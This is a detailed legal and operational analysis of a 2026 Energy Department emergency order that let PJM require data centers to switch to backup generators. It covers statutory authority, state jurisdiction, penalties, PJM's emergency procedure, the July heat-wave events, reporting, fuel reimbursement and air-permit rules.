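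There seems to be no reliable public figure for the PJM region, or for Virginia in particular. PJM tried to collect one through an April 9 presentation, *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep* (2026), which asked how many megawatts of load in each zone could switch to backup generation immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or later. Answers were due by May 12, but PJM does not appear to have published the results. As late as June 1, it was still considering improvements to its tools for identifying backup generators, according to Dajewski (2026), in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations*.

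A capacity figure would in any case overstate how much the generators could help the grid. A data center with 60 megawatts of unsynchronized generators and 40 megawatts of demand frees only 40 megawatts, because unsynchronized generators cannot send the other 20 to the grid. Some generators may also already be running under demand-response programs by the time PJM reaches this step, as those at the ACC9 data center in Ashburn were on July 3. PJM could not count their contribution twice.

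About 100 data centers would each have had to cut their draw from the grid by 60 megawatts to match the 6,113 megawatts that PJM credited to demand response on July 2.

### Whether "generation" includes a customer's own generator

The word "generation" in section 202(c) easily covers a diesel engine behind a data center, and Congress did not specify who must own the generator or who must receive the power. Factories with their own power plants were common in 1935, so Congress could have excluded customers' equipment.

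Most of the published commentary supports this reading or takes it for granted. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as covering "almost any change to the operation of the U.S. electricity system". Lawyers at Gibson Dunn, writing about a nearly identical order that Wright issued to PJM in May, said that grid operators can, with the department's approval, "compel into service" backup power at private data centers. Balch & Bingham's *Federal Power Act § 202(c)* (2026) says that Congress "framed the authority broadly" and warns that backup units and industrial sites "may be drawn into emergency service". Both firms were helping clients prepare for such orders rather than testing their legality, so the lack of an objection is only modest evidence for this reading.

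The contrary argument relies on the context in which the word "generation" appears. The other actions the Secretary may order, such as temporary connections and the interchange of power, are things electricity suppliers do with and for one another. A court might therefore limit "generation" to power for the grid, which would exclude a generator that supplies only its owner.

The history gives this argument some support. *The New Reliability Override* (Rolsma, 2025), a law-review history of the section, states that Congress designed it to let regulators force "fractious utilities to work together" in war or natural disaster. Grid operators later began using it to run power plants beyond their pollution limits. Both uses concern companies in the electricity business. From 2000 to 2024, the department's orders either required particular generators to run or connected the main Texas grid to its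 neighbors. The Congressional Research Service calls the new program for backup generators "seemingly novel".

The department has the stronger argument, at least for engines and turbines. Its reading follows the words of the statute, and moving a 60-megawatt data center onto its own generators helps the grid as much as 60 megawatts from a power plant at the same spot would. Novelty does not change the meaning of "generation", though it may make a judge more skeptical. Batteries are a harder case, because a battery releases energy that something else generated earlier. The department could call this "delivery", though that strains the word, since the power never leaves the building. This matters little in practice where the batteries only supply power for the minutes until the engines start.

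### The states' authority over generation and retail service

The more serious objection is based on how the Federal Power Act divides authority. Section 201(b)(1) gives the federal government jurisdiction over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, but not over "facilities used for the generation of electric energy", local distribution, or lines that carry power "consumed wholly by the transmitter". A data center's backup system fits at least one of these last three descriptions, and perhaps all of them, because it generates power and carries it over private wiring to the owner's own computers.

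Law firms that advise on data centers broadly agree that states ordinarily regulate retail electricity service. Pillsbury says regulators have treated even steel mills and refineries as retail customers under state oversight, because they are end users of power. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* says FERC does not regulate retail sales or distribution service. Blank Rome (2025), summarizing a FERC order on PJM, says states also have authority over the siting of generators and the generation mix.

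But these firms were writing about FERC's everyday authority. Section 201(b)(1) makes an exception where the Act "specifically" provides otherwise, and section 202(c) specifically names generation. Wright seems to have had that exception in mind in the extension order, where he called the emergency power "a specific grant of authority" over generation, delivery and transmission resources.

The Campbell ruling helps both sides. The D.C. Circuit accepted that section 202(c) lets the department briefly "sidestep states' jurisdiction over electricity generation" in an emergency, which weakens any claim that state authority over generators is absolute. But the court also stressed that states have the primary role, and a challenger would quote those passages. The case concerned a utility's power plant, however, so the judges had no reason to consider generators that belong to customers.

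A challenge would be stronger on local distribution and retail service. The statute mentions "delivery" but not retail service, and most data centers buy power from a state-regulated utility under state-approved terms. PJM acknowledged the issue in its January notice. It wrote that the companies serving retail customers would carry out the order "consistent with law" and that "alignment is needed" with the states' emergency procedures for those companies.

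When the department proposed that FERC set standard rules for connecting data centers to the grid, Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman and Virginia regulator, called direct federal authority over a retail customer "a great intrusion on state authority" in Law360's *DOE's Data Center Proposal May Spark Grid Policy Turf War*. A state would probably begin its case against the backup power order with the same objection, but it does not transfer easily. Permanent connection rules are a bigger step than a few hours on backup power, and they do not rest on an emergency clause.

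No court seems to have had the chance to rule. As of October 1, the Congressional Research Service had reported only one decision on the recent emergency orders, the one on Campbell. As of July 28, two days before the deadline for challenging the first order, the Department of Energy listed no rehearing request among the documents for the backup-power order.

### Who has to obey, and the penalties for refusing

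PJM, a private company, would give the instruction under paragraph A, but paragraph B makes it binding, so an owner who refused would be disobeying the Secretary. PJM interpreted the same language that way in January, when it told owners that "this is a requirement".

A challenger might still object that Wright left the crucial decision to PJM. The department could answer that he found that an emergency existed and set the conditions himself, leaving PJM only to judge whether the grid had met them. That answer is probably enough, since grid operators make such judgments every day and the Secretary has no control room from which to make them.

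Wright did not mention penalties, but the Federal Power Act contains several. Section 316A sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation, for violating an order issued under the part of the Act that includes section 202(c). Section 316 makes it a crime to violate an order "willfully and knowingly", with fines of up to $25,000 a day. Section 314 allows the government to ask a federal court for an injunction. The department would probably have to bring the case, because the emergency power belongs to the Secretary, not FERC.

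Exposure to these penalties differs among the companies involved:

- **PJM** could decline to use the authority without violating anything, since paragraph A only permits it to act.
- **Transmission owners and distribution companies** are in a less certain position. Wright allowed PJM to "call upon" them, but he directed only "PJM and backup generation resources" to comply. Transmission owners have a separate duty to follow PJM's operating instructions.
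- **Generator owners** are the most exposed. Wright addressed the order to the "resources", which are machines, and he must have meant whoever controls them. In a leased data center that may be the landlord, even though the tenant's computers bear the risk.

A penalty case against an owner would be hard to win, because the instruction would have passed through one or two other companies before reaching the site. The owner could also claim that it did not know the order applied to it. That would be believable for a 30-megawatt site, since the order has no size threshold and its exemptions are vague, but much less so for a 300-megawatt site whose utility had warned it the day before.

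FERC is developing clearer rules for large customers that choose new transmission services that limit how much grid power they take. In June it told PJM to end such service for a customer that twice fails to follow an instruction to cut its use, according to the National Law Review. PJM has proposed starting those services in June 2029, and they would not cover a data center with ordinary service.

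### Whether a utility could cut off a site's grid supply

A fine takes months to impose, which is too slow for a grid operator with minutes to avoid a blackout. If an owner refused to comply, it would be quicker for the utility to disconnect the site. Bryson asked Wright to make clear that this was among the "lawful actions" available. Wright did not mention disconnection and wrote only that PJM could call on the utilities "to implement this Order as needed".

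Some descriptions of these orders overlook the omission. Before Wright acted, the Center for Progressive Reform wrote that the order PJM wanted would direct large loads "to disconnect from the grid". Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) reported that PJM could "curtail power to data centers with backup generation" under the May order. Both treat two different acts as one, though they describe the likely effect well enough.

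In the simpler case, the owner switches the site from grid power to its own generators. If the Secretary can order the generators to run at all, he can almost certainly order this switch. An unsynchronized generator cannot share a load with the grid, so the site has to stop drawing grid power before its generators can take over. An instruction to run such a generator therefore includes an instruction to leave the grid temporarily. Wright also quoted PJM's plan to use the generators "instead of grid power".

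The situation is different if the utility opens the circuit against the owner's wishes. If the generators then fail to start, the site loses power, and the utility has in effect cut off one chosen customer. The Secretary may order whatever "delivery" will best meet the emergency, and the department could argue that this includes deciding who goes without power. But the authority to require delivery does not obviously include the authority to stop it. The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the orders on the department's website has tested even the curtailment of generators, where an operator tells a plant to produce less. Cutting off a retail customer would go further, into an area that states regulate closely.

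PJM's documents do not settle the matter. In earlier drafts of the emergency manual, PJM told transmission owners to disconnect large loads and described utilities doing so remotely or by sending staff to open the equipment by hand. By June 4 PJM was replacing much of this with wording about operating on backup generation, and the final manual of June 24 contains no instruction to disconnect anyone. Three days later, Bryson asked Wright for the power to order disconnections.

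Once load shedding has begun, PJM and the utilities do not need Wright's order to cut customers off. NERC's standards already require them to have plans for load shedding, and those plans could include cutting off a data center. Disconnection is harder to justify just before load shedding, when a utility would be cutting off one customer for refusing to run its generators while everyone else still had power. Wright's order is a weak basis for doing that, because PJM expressly requested the authority and the order does not mention it. The utility would be safer relying on its state-approved terms of service or its contract with the customer.

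## How a data center would be told to switch to its own generators

PJM would have passed any instruction to data centers through the transmission owners and local utilities. Its 15-minute target covers both relaying the instruction and switching to generators. Before giving the instruction, PJM would have worked through most of a ten-step emergency procedure, which implements EOP-011-4, a mandatory NERC standard.

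### What the NERC standard requires before level 3

Under EOP-011-4, every Balancing Authority must keep a plan for power shortages, and its Reliability Coordinator must review it. The plan must include load shedding and may include public appeals for voluntary cuts in electricity use. The Department of Energy's extension order quotes the parts of the standard that concern July's events.

The standard's conditions for a level 3 alert create a rough order of measures, though they do not rank every one. Before requesting the alert, the Balancing Authority must "make use of all available resources", including power plants and contracted demand cuts. Once level 3 is in force, the Balancing Authority must immediately do whatever is needed to protect the wider grid, which may include load shedding. Appeals for voluntary cuts in demand can come at any point.

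Under Wright's order, data centers could be told to switch to their backup generators as a last resort just before level 3, or during level 3. Switching beforehand could prevent an outage altogether. But if a large power plant fails without warning, PJM might have to cut off some customers first, because utilities must be able to shed load within 5 minutes, and then use the data centers' generators to help reconnect them.

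The standard's duty to use "all available resources" falls on the Balancing Authority, not on its customers, so it does not require data centers to run their backup generators. In its emergency manual, Manual 13, PJM treats most requests to run a customer's own generator as voluntary, "at the discretion of the BtMG owner" (BtMG is behind-the-meter generation, on the customer's side of the electricity meter). Without an emergency order, PJM could have asked data centers to switch to their generators but could not have required it.

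### Where backup generators fit in PJM's procedure

PJM added the backup-generator procedure to Manual 13 on June 24, 2026, as Attachment O. It has two stages, an "Emergency Use of Back-up Generators Warning" and an "Emergency Use of Back-up Generators Action". PJM uses the first to tell utilities to prepare and the second to tell them to have data centers switch to their own generators. Both come after the seventh of the manual's ten steps for a supply shortage.

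| Step | PJM's measure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-emergency load management | Customers under contract must cut demand, with 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice |
| 2 | Emergency load management | More contracted cuts, with a level 2 alert |
| 3 | Primary reserve warning | PJM warns that reserves are below the requirement |
| 4 | Maximum generation emergency | Plants exceed their normal economic output, and PJM seeks emergency purchases |
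| 5 | Voltage reduction warning | Power stations cut their own non-critical use |
| 6 | Non-essential building load | Utilities switch off unneeded power in their own offices |
| 7 | Deploy all resources | All generators go to full output at once |
| Attachment O | Backup generators Warning, then Action | Large loads prepare, then switch within 15 minutes |
| 8 | Manual load dump warning | Utilities prepare to shed load, with a level 3 alert |
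| 9 | Voltage reduction | Utilities lower the supply voltage, normally by 5% |
| 10 | Manual load dump | Utilities cut off customers within 5 minutes |

Dispatchers may change the order or skip steps. Step 7, for example, is meant for emergencies that develop too fast for the usual instructions.

Some customers' generators run well before Attachment O applies. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) defines emergency demand response, the contracted cuts in step 2, as coming from on-site generators whose permits allow them to run only after a level 2 alert. The order was aimed at generators not already used this way.

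PJM also gives a reason, which Wright did not, for using data centers' generators before reducing voltage. The demand that a voltage reduction would remove counts toward PJM's contingency reserves, the spare capacity it keeps in case a large plant or line fails. Reducing voltage early would use up part of those reserves. The amount is fairly small. In recent tests, voltage reduction lowered demand across the region by 0.7%, which would have been about 1,100 megawatts at the July 2 peak.

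Under Attachment O, PJM issues the Warning before the Action and declares level 3 as soon as it issues the Action. A data center that received the instruction would therefore probably be switching to its own generators while its utility prepared to shed load.

### From the control room to the customer

PJM can give the first notice a day ahead by posting a message that it may apply for an emergency order. Transmission owners then tell PJM how much large load in their areas could move to backup power within 15 minutes.

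If conditions worsen, PJM issues the Warning over its All-Call system, which broadcasts to its members' control rooms. The Warning includes an expected number of megawatts for each affected transmission owner. PJM issues the Action over the same system, and the 15 minutes start with that call. If the transmission owner and the local utility each took four minutes to pass it on, the data center would have seven minutes left.

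PJM asks for an amount of power and does not name sites. In a supply shortage, it first uses all the large loads that can switch in time in zones short of power, before turning to zones with power to spare. Attachment O has no rule for choosing among data centers in the same zone, so that choice would fall to the transmission owners and local utilities.

When the emergency ends, data centers receive permission to go back to grid power through the same chain. Paragraph B of the order allows "sufficient time for orderly ramp down", so a site doesn't have to stop its generators the moment the alert ends. A staged return also helps PJM, because hundreds of megawatts of demand reappearing at once could cause another shortage.

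### When the problem is a power line

Attachment O has a second procedure, for transmission emergencies, when a region has enough generation but its lines cannot safely carry the power to customers. PJM then chooses areas by how much cutting demand there would relieve the overloaded line. A 100-megawatt cut at one site might take 30 megawatts off the line, while the same cut elsewhere might take off only 5.

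This procedure does not fit the order well, because paragraph A gives PJM authority before or during a level 3 alert, and under Manual 13 the transmission procedures do not trigger these alerts. Bryson had asked for authority that also covered an "IROL" event, a breach of an operating limit that keeps a local failure from spreading. Wright quoted that request in the extension order but left the term out of paragraph A.

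The mismatch could have mattered in July, because PJM lists both of that month's backup-generator warnings under "Transmission Security", the heading for its transmission procedures. If PJM had gone on to issue the Action, a reluctant data center could have argued that the condition in paragraph A had not been met. PJM could reasonably have replied that Wright explained "before declaring" level 3 as "before firm load interruption", and that an overloaded line can also lead to load shedding. A level 2 alert was also in force on July 2, which makes PJM's reading easier to accept. But Wright should have stated plainly in the order that it covered transmission emergencies.

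### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that customers in one part of the PJM region want 20,900 megawatts on a hot evening, while local plants and imports can supply only 20,000. The shortfall is 900 megawatts, and PJM issues the Action. Four data centers in the area have unsynchronized generators:

| Data center | Drawing from the grid (MW) | Load its generators can carry (MW) | Relief to the grid (MW) |
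|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 320 | 300 |
| B | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| C | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 700 | 750 | 650 |

Data center A has 20 megawatts more than it needs but cannot send the surplus to anyone else. Data center C can move only part of its load. Data center D is already running its generators under a demand-response contract, so it has nothing more to offer.

The switch lowers demand on the grid to 20,250 megawatts and the shortfall to 250 megawatts. Although none of these generators is synchronized to the grid, they reduce the shortfall as much as a new 650-megawatt power plant would have. They can be more useful than a distant plant because no transmission line has to carry their power into the area.

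If each home uses 4 kilowatts, utilities would have had to cut off 225,000 homes at a time to cover the original shortfall. With the data centers on their own generators, utilities have to cut off 62,500, or 162,500 fewer. Utilities try to rotate outages, and if a different group lost power each hour for three hours, the total would fall from 675,000 homes to 187,500. In practice, the cuts would also affect shops and offices, so fewer homes would lose power.

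The result depends heavily on the largest sites. If B's generators fail and the site stays on the grid, the relief drops to 400 megawatts and utilities have to cut off 125,000 homes at a time, twice as many as planned.

### What happened from July 1 to 7

In May, PJM forecast a summer peak of about 156 gigawatts, or about 169 in an unlikely but plausible case, according to *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026). By July 1, it expected demand to reach about 166 gigawatts the next day. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported on the morning of July 2 that this would break the 2006 record of 165.563 gigawatts.

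The two measures of the July 2 peak fall on either side of that record:

| July 2 load | Megawatts | Compared with the 2006 record |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in PJM's June 27 application | 162,860 | 2,703 below |
| Forecast reported on July 1 | About 166,000 | Slightly above |
| Highest load actually served | 162,713 | 2,850 below |
| Preliminary estimate without demand response | 168,158 | 2,595 above |

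*June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that the load actually served peaked at 5:55 p.m. That figure is for a single moment, while the 2006 record is an hourly average. The estimate without demand response better measures what customers wanted. It was about 1% above the forecast reported on July 1 and close to 169,128 megawatts, a level that S&P Global reported PJM had given a one-in-ten chance.

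PJM had little spare capacity at the peak. In its summer outlook, PJM (2026) counted about 180,200 megawatts of generating capacity and 7,800 megawatts of contracted demand response. Subtracting the 18,100 megawatts of forced outages on July 2 from the generating capacity leaves 162,100 megawatts, slightly less than the load PJM served. This rough calculation ignores imports, exports and other limits on output, but it shows why PJM needed demand response. Customers delivered an estimated 5,037 megawatts more of it on July 3.

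Transmission lines were under strain as well as power plants. Congestion helped push some local prices in the Delmarva Power area above $4,000 per megawatt-hour, according to Grid Status' *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*. This fits PJM's decision to list its backup-generator warnings under transmission security.

PJM issued its first warning at 5:32 p.m. on July 2, only 23 minutes before the peak. It would have had to issue the Action by 5:40 to have data centers on their own power by the 5:55 peak. The warning stayed in place for almost two and a half hours after the peak. One likely reason is that solar output falls faster than demand in the evening. In an August review of the event, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, Baker (2026) named the peak in net load (demand minus wind and solar power) as one of the difficulties.

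In the extension request, Bresler indicated that PJM would have used the generators only if there had been "contingencies", which in grid operation usually means the loss of a power plant or a line. PJM was therefore at least one failure away from using them, and Bresler did not say which failures would have been enough. The warning was a serious precaution, but the letter does not show that PJM was minutes away from giving the instruction.

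No public record shows that PJM directed any generator to run under the order between July 1 and 7. The American Public Power Association reported that the step "was not required" on July 2 and that customers' service was unaffected, which is consistent with PJM's statement and log.

Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had said that sites would use backup power "if directed and where appropriate", Wittenberg and Storrow reported. But PJM never issued the Action, so nobody knows how many megawatts data centers would have delivered or how quickly.

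### What could go wrong

A large data center needs many engines to start together. If a 60-megawatt site has 20 generators of 3 megawatts each, and each has a 99% chance of starting, the chance that all 20 will start is only about 82%. With one spare generator, the chance that at least 20 will start is about 98%. These illustrative figures assume that generators fail independently. Often they don't, because contaminated fuel or a faulty control system can stop several engines at once.

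A generator that fails an hour after starting could be worse for PJM than one that never starts. The data center would either lose power or go back to the grid, and if it went back, PJM would suddenly have to serve demand it thought it had removed.

Fuel is probably a smaller problem in an emergency that lasts one evening. As a rule of thumb, a large diesel generator burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 60-megawatt site would need roughly 12,600 gallons for three hours and about 100,000 for a full day. If the heat lasted for several days, many sites might need deliveries at the same time. Sites that had already been running their generators for demand response would start with less fuel.

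The short notice is harder to fix. A data center that hears nothing until the Action may need most of the 15 minutes to find out whether the instruction applies to it. The Warning is supposed to prevent this, but it only helps if the utility passes it on and someone at the site has the authority to respond. ReliabilityFirst credited communication between PJM and its members with helping to avoid disruptions in July. That is good evidence that this part of the process works, but no customer had to take the last step of switching to its own generators.

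A successful switch can also disturb the grid. On July 22, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected, cutting demand by 3.8 gigawatts in the largest event of its kind in PJM's history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). The lost demand was more than 2% of the load PJM served at the July 2 peak. When demand falls that fast, power plants briefly produce too much power, which raises the grid's frequency and can raise local voltage. PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

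The July 22 loss was unplanned. Under the backup-power order, PJM would know roughly how much demand was about to leave the grid and where, and during a shortage it would want that demand to leave. But Attachment O sets only a deadline for leaving, with no requirement to leave in stages, so several large sites could still switch in the same minute. PJM does plan to return sites to grid power in steps after a transmission emergency. It would be sensible to switch them to generators in steps too, at least in Northern Virginia, where so many data centers are close together.

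## Duration, reporting and payment

PJM held its authority over backup generators for seven days in early July 2026. If PJM had used that authority, it would have had to send the Energy Department a list of the generators within a day. Neither Wright nor PJM had settled who would pay for the fuel.

### The exact periods

| Order | Took effect (Eastern Time) | Expired (Eastern Time) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
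| No. 202-26-33 | 11:59 PM, June 30 | 11:59 PM, July 3 | 3 days |
| No. 202-26-33A | 11:59 PM, July 3 | 11:59 PM, July 7 | 4 days |

Paragraph A of the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-33* (2026) authorizes PJM to act "From June 30", but paragraph J sets the start at 11:59 p.m. that day, as Bryson had requested. Wright found that the emergency had existed since June 29, so by his account it had lasted almost two days before PJM could act under the order.

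Bresler asked for an extension through July 6, and Wright granted one through July 7. PJM's separate authority to run power plants beyond their permit limits lasted only through July 6, according to Bresler. On July 7, PJM could therefore have called on data centers as a last resort, but it could no longer have run plants beyond their permit limits, which it would normally have done first.

PJM could not have called on the generators during most of the seven days' 168 hours. In its January notice about an earlier order with similar wording, PJM described the trigger as "a very discrete and narrow triggering event". PJM issued two backup-generator warnings in July, both within the first order's three days, and none during the four-day extension. The first warning lasted 2 hours and 48 minutes.

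### Renewal and the duties that outlast the order

Under paragraph J, PJM had to request any renewal before the order expired. Bresler cited the rule in his July 3 letter, and Wright signed the extension the same day. Paragraph J does not prolong the authority while the department considers a request, so if Wright had signed at 1 a.m. on July 4, PJM would have been without it for about an hour.

PJM could have applied for a new order even if it had missed the deadline. It applied for one on July 13, six days after the extension expired, and the Department of Energy made the new authority effective at 11:59 PM on July 14. PJM therefore had no authority over backup generators for a week. The renewal rule is mainly useful for avoiding such a gap during a heat wave. Both July periods were far shorter than the 90 days that section 202(c) allows for an order that conflicts with environmental law.

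When the order expired, PJM lost the power to direct generators, but paragraph J preserves "reporting requirements and compliance obligations, as applicable". If PJM had directed generators to run on the evening of July 7, it would still have had to report them on July 8 and answer the department's later questions, and the owners would still have had to complete their environmental records. Wright did not define "compliance obligations", but an owner who disobeyed on July 2 could presumably still face a penalty after July 7.

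The order is less clear about generators that were still running when it expired. This could have happened if PJM had started them at 10:30 PM on July 7 and the shortage had lasted past midnight. Paragraph B allows time for an orderly shutdown after the alert ends, but it does not mention the order's expiry. Under paragraph H, owners must comply with ordinary federal, state and local law once the order expires, so an owner could not have safely relied on paragraph B to keep its generators running into July 8. PJM could have avoided the problem by obtaining another extension on the afternoon of July 7.

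### The report to the department

Paragraph F requires PJM to notify the department by email no later than the day after it directs any backup generators to run. For an instruction on the evening of July 2, the notice would have been due on July 3. PJM must list all the generators it directed to run. The department can also ask for more information about the order's "environmental and other impacts".

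PJM could not have compiled that list from its own control-room records, because it does not choose individual sites. In a January notice, it asked data centers to work with their transmission owners to supply the names by 11 a.m. the next day. Attachment O of PJM's manual has no equivalent step, so the January notice is the best guide to how PJM would have collected the names.

The list would have given the department fairly little information, because PJM did not have to report how many megawatts each site moved off the grid, how long its generators ran, or whether they started at all. It would include a data center whose generators failed after an instruction, but not ACC9 in Ashburn, which ran its generators for demand response.

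The department's general regulations, in the eCFR's *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981), require more detailed reporting when it orders a transfer of power. The company receiving the power must report each month on the daily amounts, the suppliers and the estimated costs. But a data center that supplies only itself transfers no power, so the department would probably have had to request those figures specifically.

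No report of generators directed to run from July 1 to 7 appears to be public. As of July 28, the Department of Energy listed none on its page for the backup-power order. Wright did not require the department to publish the reports, so their absence from the page is weak evidence that no generators were directed to run. PJM's statement that it never used the authority is stronger evidence. In January, PJM told customers that "If no directive is given, there is no reporting requirement". It was explaining a reporting rule with the same wording as paragraph F. A warning to prepare would not have required a report either.

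### Who would pay for the fuel

Wright addressed payment in paragraph G of the order, without setting a price or specifying who would pay. He directed affected parties to file with FERC any "tariff, tariff revisions or waivers" needed to carry out the order. A tariff contains a company's official rates and terms, and a waiver lets the company depart from them in a particular case. He then wrote, "Rate recovery is available pursuant to 16 U.S.C. § 824a(c)."

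Under Section 202(c), the affected parties first try to agree on terms. If they cannot, the government can hold a hearing and set "just and reasonable" terms, including "compensation or reimbursement". The hearing can be held after the emergency order takes effect, so a dispute about money would not have delayed PJM's instruction. The section provides only that the government "may" set these terms, so it does not guarantee payment.

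Under the 1981 regulations, the department sets the conditions of service and refers rate disputes to FERC. An applicant is supposed to include "specific proposals to compensate" the suppliers. Bryson included none in PJM's June 27 letter, and Wright granted the request anyway.

The regulations fit data centers poorly because the department wrote them mainly for utilities that supply emergency power to one another. They apply to any "entity" that owns or operates generating facilities, which could include a data center company, but the definition of an entity begins with "a private or public corporation (utility)", and a data center company is not a utility. FERC would probably have to decide whether such a company could use the procedure.

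PJM has not explained who would pay either. In January it only repeated the sentence about rate recovery to its large customers, and Attachment O has no payment terms. There appears to be no public filing that seeks payment for a data center under the July order. PJM directed no generators to run, so owners had no resulting fuel costs to recover, though some may have spent money on preparing.

An owner would have had to buy the fuel and seek reimbursement later. At an assumed $4 a gallon, the 12,600 gallons that a 60-megawatt site burns in three hours would cost $50,400, or $280 per megawatt-hour. The site would also avoid buying 180 megawatt-hours from the grid. If it usually pays $80 per megawatt-hour, it would save $14,400, for a net cost of $36,000. But a customer that pays the hourly wholesale price might save money by leaving the grid, since some local prices passed $4,000 per megawatt-hour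 on July 2. A fair reimbursement would subtract any savings.

The local utility could pay the owner and recover the cost through retail rates, if state regulators agreed. PJM could instead collect the money from wholesale buyers, who would pass it on to their customers. PJM proposed this approach, with charges for all wholesale consumers in its region, when Wright ordered two units at the Eddystone power plant in Pennsylvania to stay available.

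Public Citizen, an advocacy group, protested to FERC that PJM had not shown that consumers throughout the region would benefit. That objection would be stronger in a local emergency, because it would be hard to justify charging customers in Chicago for diesel burned to relieve a power line into northern Virginia.

FERC has approved regional cost sharing for other section 202(c) orders. Utility Dive reported that FERC allowed two Indiana utilities to spread the cost of keeping coal plants open across MISO's northern and central regions, and that in its decision on the Campbell plant, FERC left parties free to argue later that particular costs were imprudent.

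Even a power plant's owner does not automatically recover the costs of complying with an emergency order. On October 19, 2026, FERC again rejected a proposal by TransAlta, which owns the Centralia plant, to recover such costs. According to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), FERC rejected it "without prejudice", so TransAlta can try again.

A data center would have a weaker case for payment than these companies, which sell electricity as their business. Households that lose power in a rotating outage ordinarily receive nothing, and a data center on its own generators would keep its computers running. But the government would be making the data center's owner burn fuel so that other people could have power, and PJM pays demand-response customers for the same reduction. That is a good reason to reimburse the net cost of the fuel, but a weaker reason to pay the owner as if it had sold electricity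 to the grid.

### Paragraph I and sites already paid to cut demand

PJM's capacity market pays power plants and other resources for promising to be available when needed, in addition to what they earn for the power they produce. Under paragraph I, a backup generator subject to the order "shall not be considered a capacity resource". Its owner therefore cannot claim a capacity payment just because PJM might call on the generator in an emergency. PJM presumably also cannot count such generators toward the capacity it must secure in advance.

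Wright based paragraph I on the shortage of facilities and "other causes". He mentioned only generating facilities in the first order and added transmission in the extension, but this change has no obvious effect on payment. He did not explain why a shortage should disqualify a generator. It is probably because generators commit capacity ahead of time, and the order was for an emergency in which those commitments had proved insufficient.

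The paragraph does not exclude every kind of payment. PJM's older tariff rules (PJM 2013) had an "Energy Only Option", which gave an energy payment but no capacity payment to customers who reduced their load in an emergency, including those who used unsynchronized generators to do so. Nobody has a right to payment under those rules now, but PJM could ask FERC to approve something similar under paragraph G.

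Paragraph I is harder to apply to a data center already in a demand-response program. Curtailment service providers combine many customers' promised cuts in demand and sell them in the capacity market. PJM (2022) told FERC that committed demand response earns capacity revenue "like any other committed Generation Capacity Resource". A data center may deliver its promised cut by running its own generators. Read literally, paragraph I could remove that arrangement's capacity status.

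Wright probably did not mean to cancel existing contracts. Nothing else in the order suggests it, and the provider has sold a cut in demand rather than the generator itself. Canceling the contracts could also have reduced the 7,800 megawatts of demand response that PJM was counting on. The more sensible reading is that the order neither gives an owner capacity status nor takes away any it already has. Wright could have removed the doubt by saying so in the order.

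The figures below are for a 60-megawatt data center whose generators can carry its entire load. They assume a capacity price of $300 per megawatt per day and the same $4 diesel price.

| | Without a contract | With a contract to cut all 60 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity revenue for a year | None | $6.57 million, shared with the provider |
| When it switches to generators | When PJM issues the Action | Earlier, when PJM calls on demand response |
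| Fuel for three hours | $50,400 | $50,400 |
| Further relief available under the order | 60 MW | None |
| Likely source of payment | An uncertain claim under section 202(c) | The contract |

If the contract covered only 40 megawatts, the site might still be drawing 20 from the grid when PJM issued the Action. PJM could then use the order to move those 20 megawatts to backup power, and the owner could seek reimbursement only for them. The owner should not be paid again for the 40 it had already sold.

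Analysts at Capstone, a research firm, criticized the January orders for offering no "revenue stream to incentivize participation" beyond existing demand response, according to Utility Dive. They also objected that grid operators had no way to call on the generators. PJM has since written a procedure for doing so, but the criticism about revenue still applied in July.

Paying less under an emergency order than under a contract makes some sense. Owners that PJM can call on anyway have a reason to sign up for demand response and earn capacity revenue. If emergency payments were generous, they might do better to wait for a shortage instead, which would leave PJM with fewer cuts in demand it could rely on. Some owners do not have that choice, however, because their air permits may not allow their generators to run for demand response.

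## Air-pollution limits while the order was in force

Federal rules let a data center run diesel generators without modern exhaust controls if it uses them mainly in emergencies. An owner who runs them to help the grid can lose that exemption. Section 202(c) removes that risk when the Secretary's order requires a generator to run, but probably not when the owner starts it early.

### The federal rules for emergency engines

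The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for stationary engines under the Clean Air Act. It defines an emergency engine as one that supplies power in an emergency, such as a failure of the local utility's supply, and sets no limit on the hours it may run during one. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Reciprocating Internal Combustion Engines* (2022) restricts other uses:

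- Maintenance and testing may take up to 100 hours per calendar year.
- Up to 50 of those 100 hours may go to other non-emergency running.
- With one exception, the owner may not use the 50 hours for demand response, for "peak shaving" (cutting a site's grid use at the busiest times) or to earn money by supplying power.

An engine that breaks these limits must meet the standards for non-emergency engines. Those engines generally need active pollution controls and are known as Tier IV units, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Emergency Generator Air Permit Guidelines* (2025). Emergency engines are generally Tier II units, which lack such controls.

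EPA has changed its position on demand response several times. In 2010 it allowed emergency engines to run for 15 hours a year in demand-response programs when a blackout threatened. In 2013 it raised the limit to 100 hours and let owners run the engines once a grid operator had declared a level 2 alert, or when voltage or frequency fell at least 5% below standard. EPA made the 2013 change partly to accommodate what it believed was a PJM rule that generators be available for 60 hours.

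Delaware, several power companies and an environmental group sued. The D.C. Circuit struck down the 100-hour allowance as arbitrary and capricious in *Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). It faulted EPA for not answering objections that the rule could make the grid less reliable by displacing other sources of power. The ruling took effect in May 2016, and EPA removed the allowance from its published regulations in 2022.

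Under the 2013 rule, PJM's level 2 alert on July 2 would have let owners run emergency engines for demand response. Since the ruling, a level 2 alert alone has not been enough to allow this.

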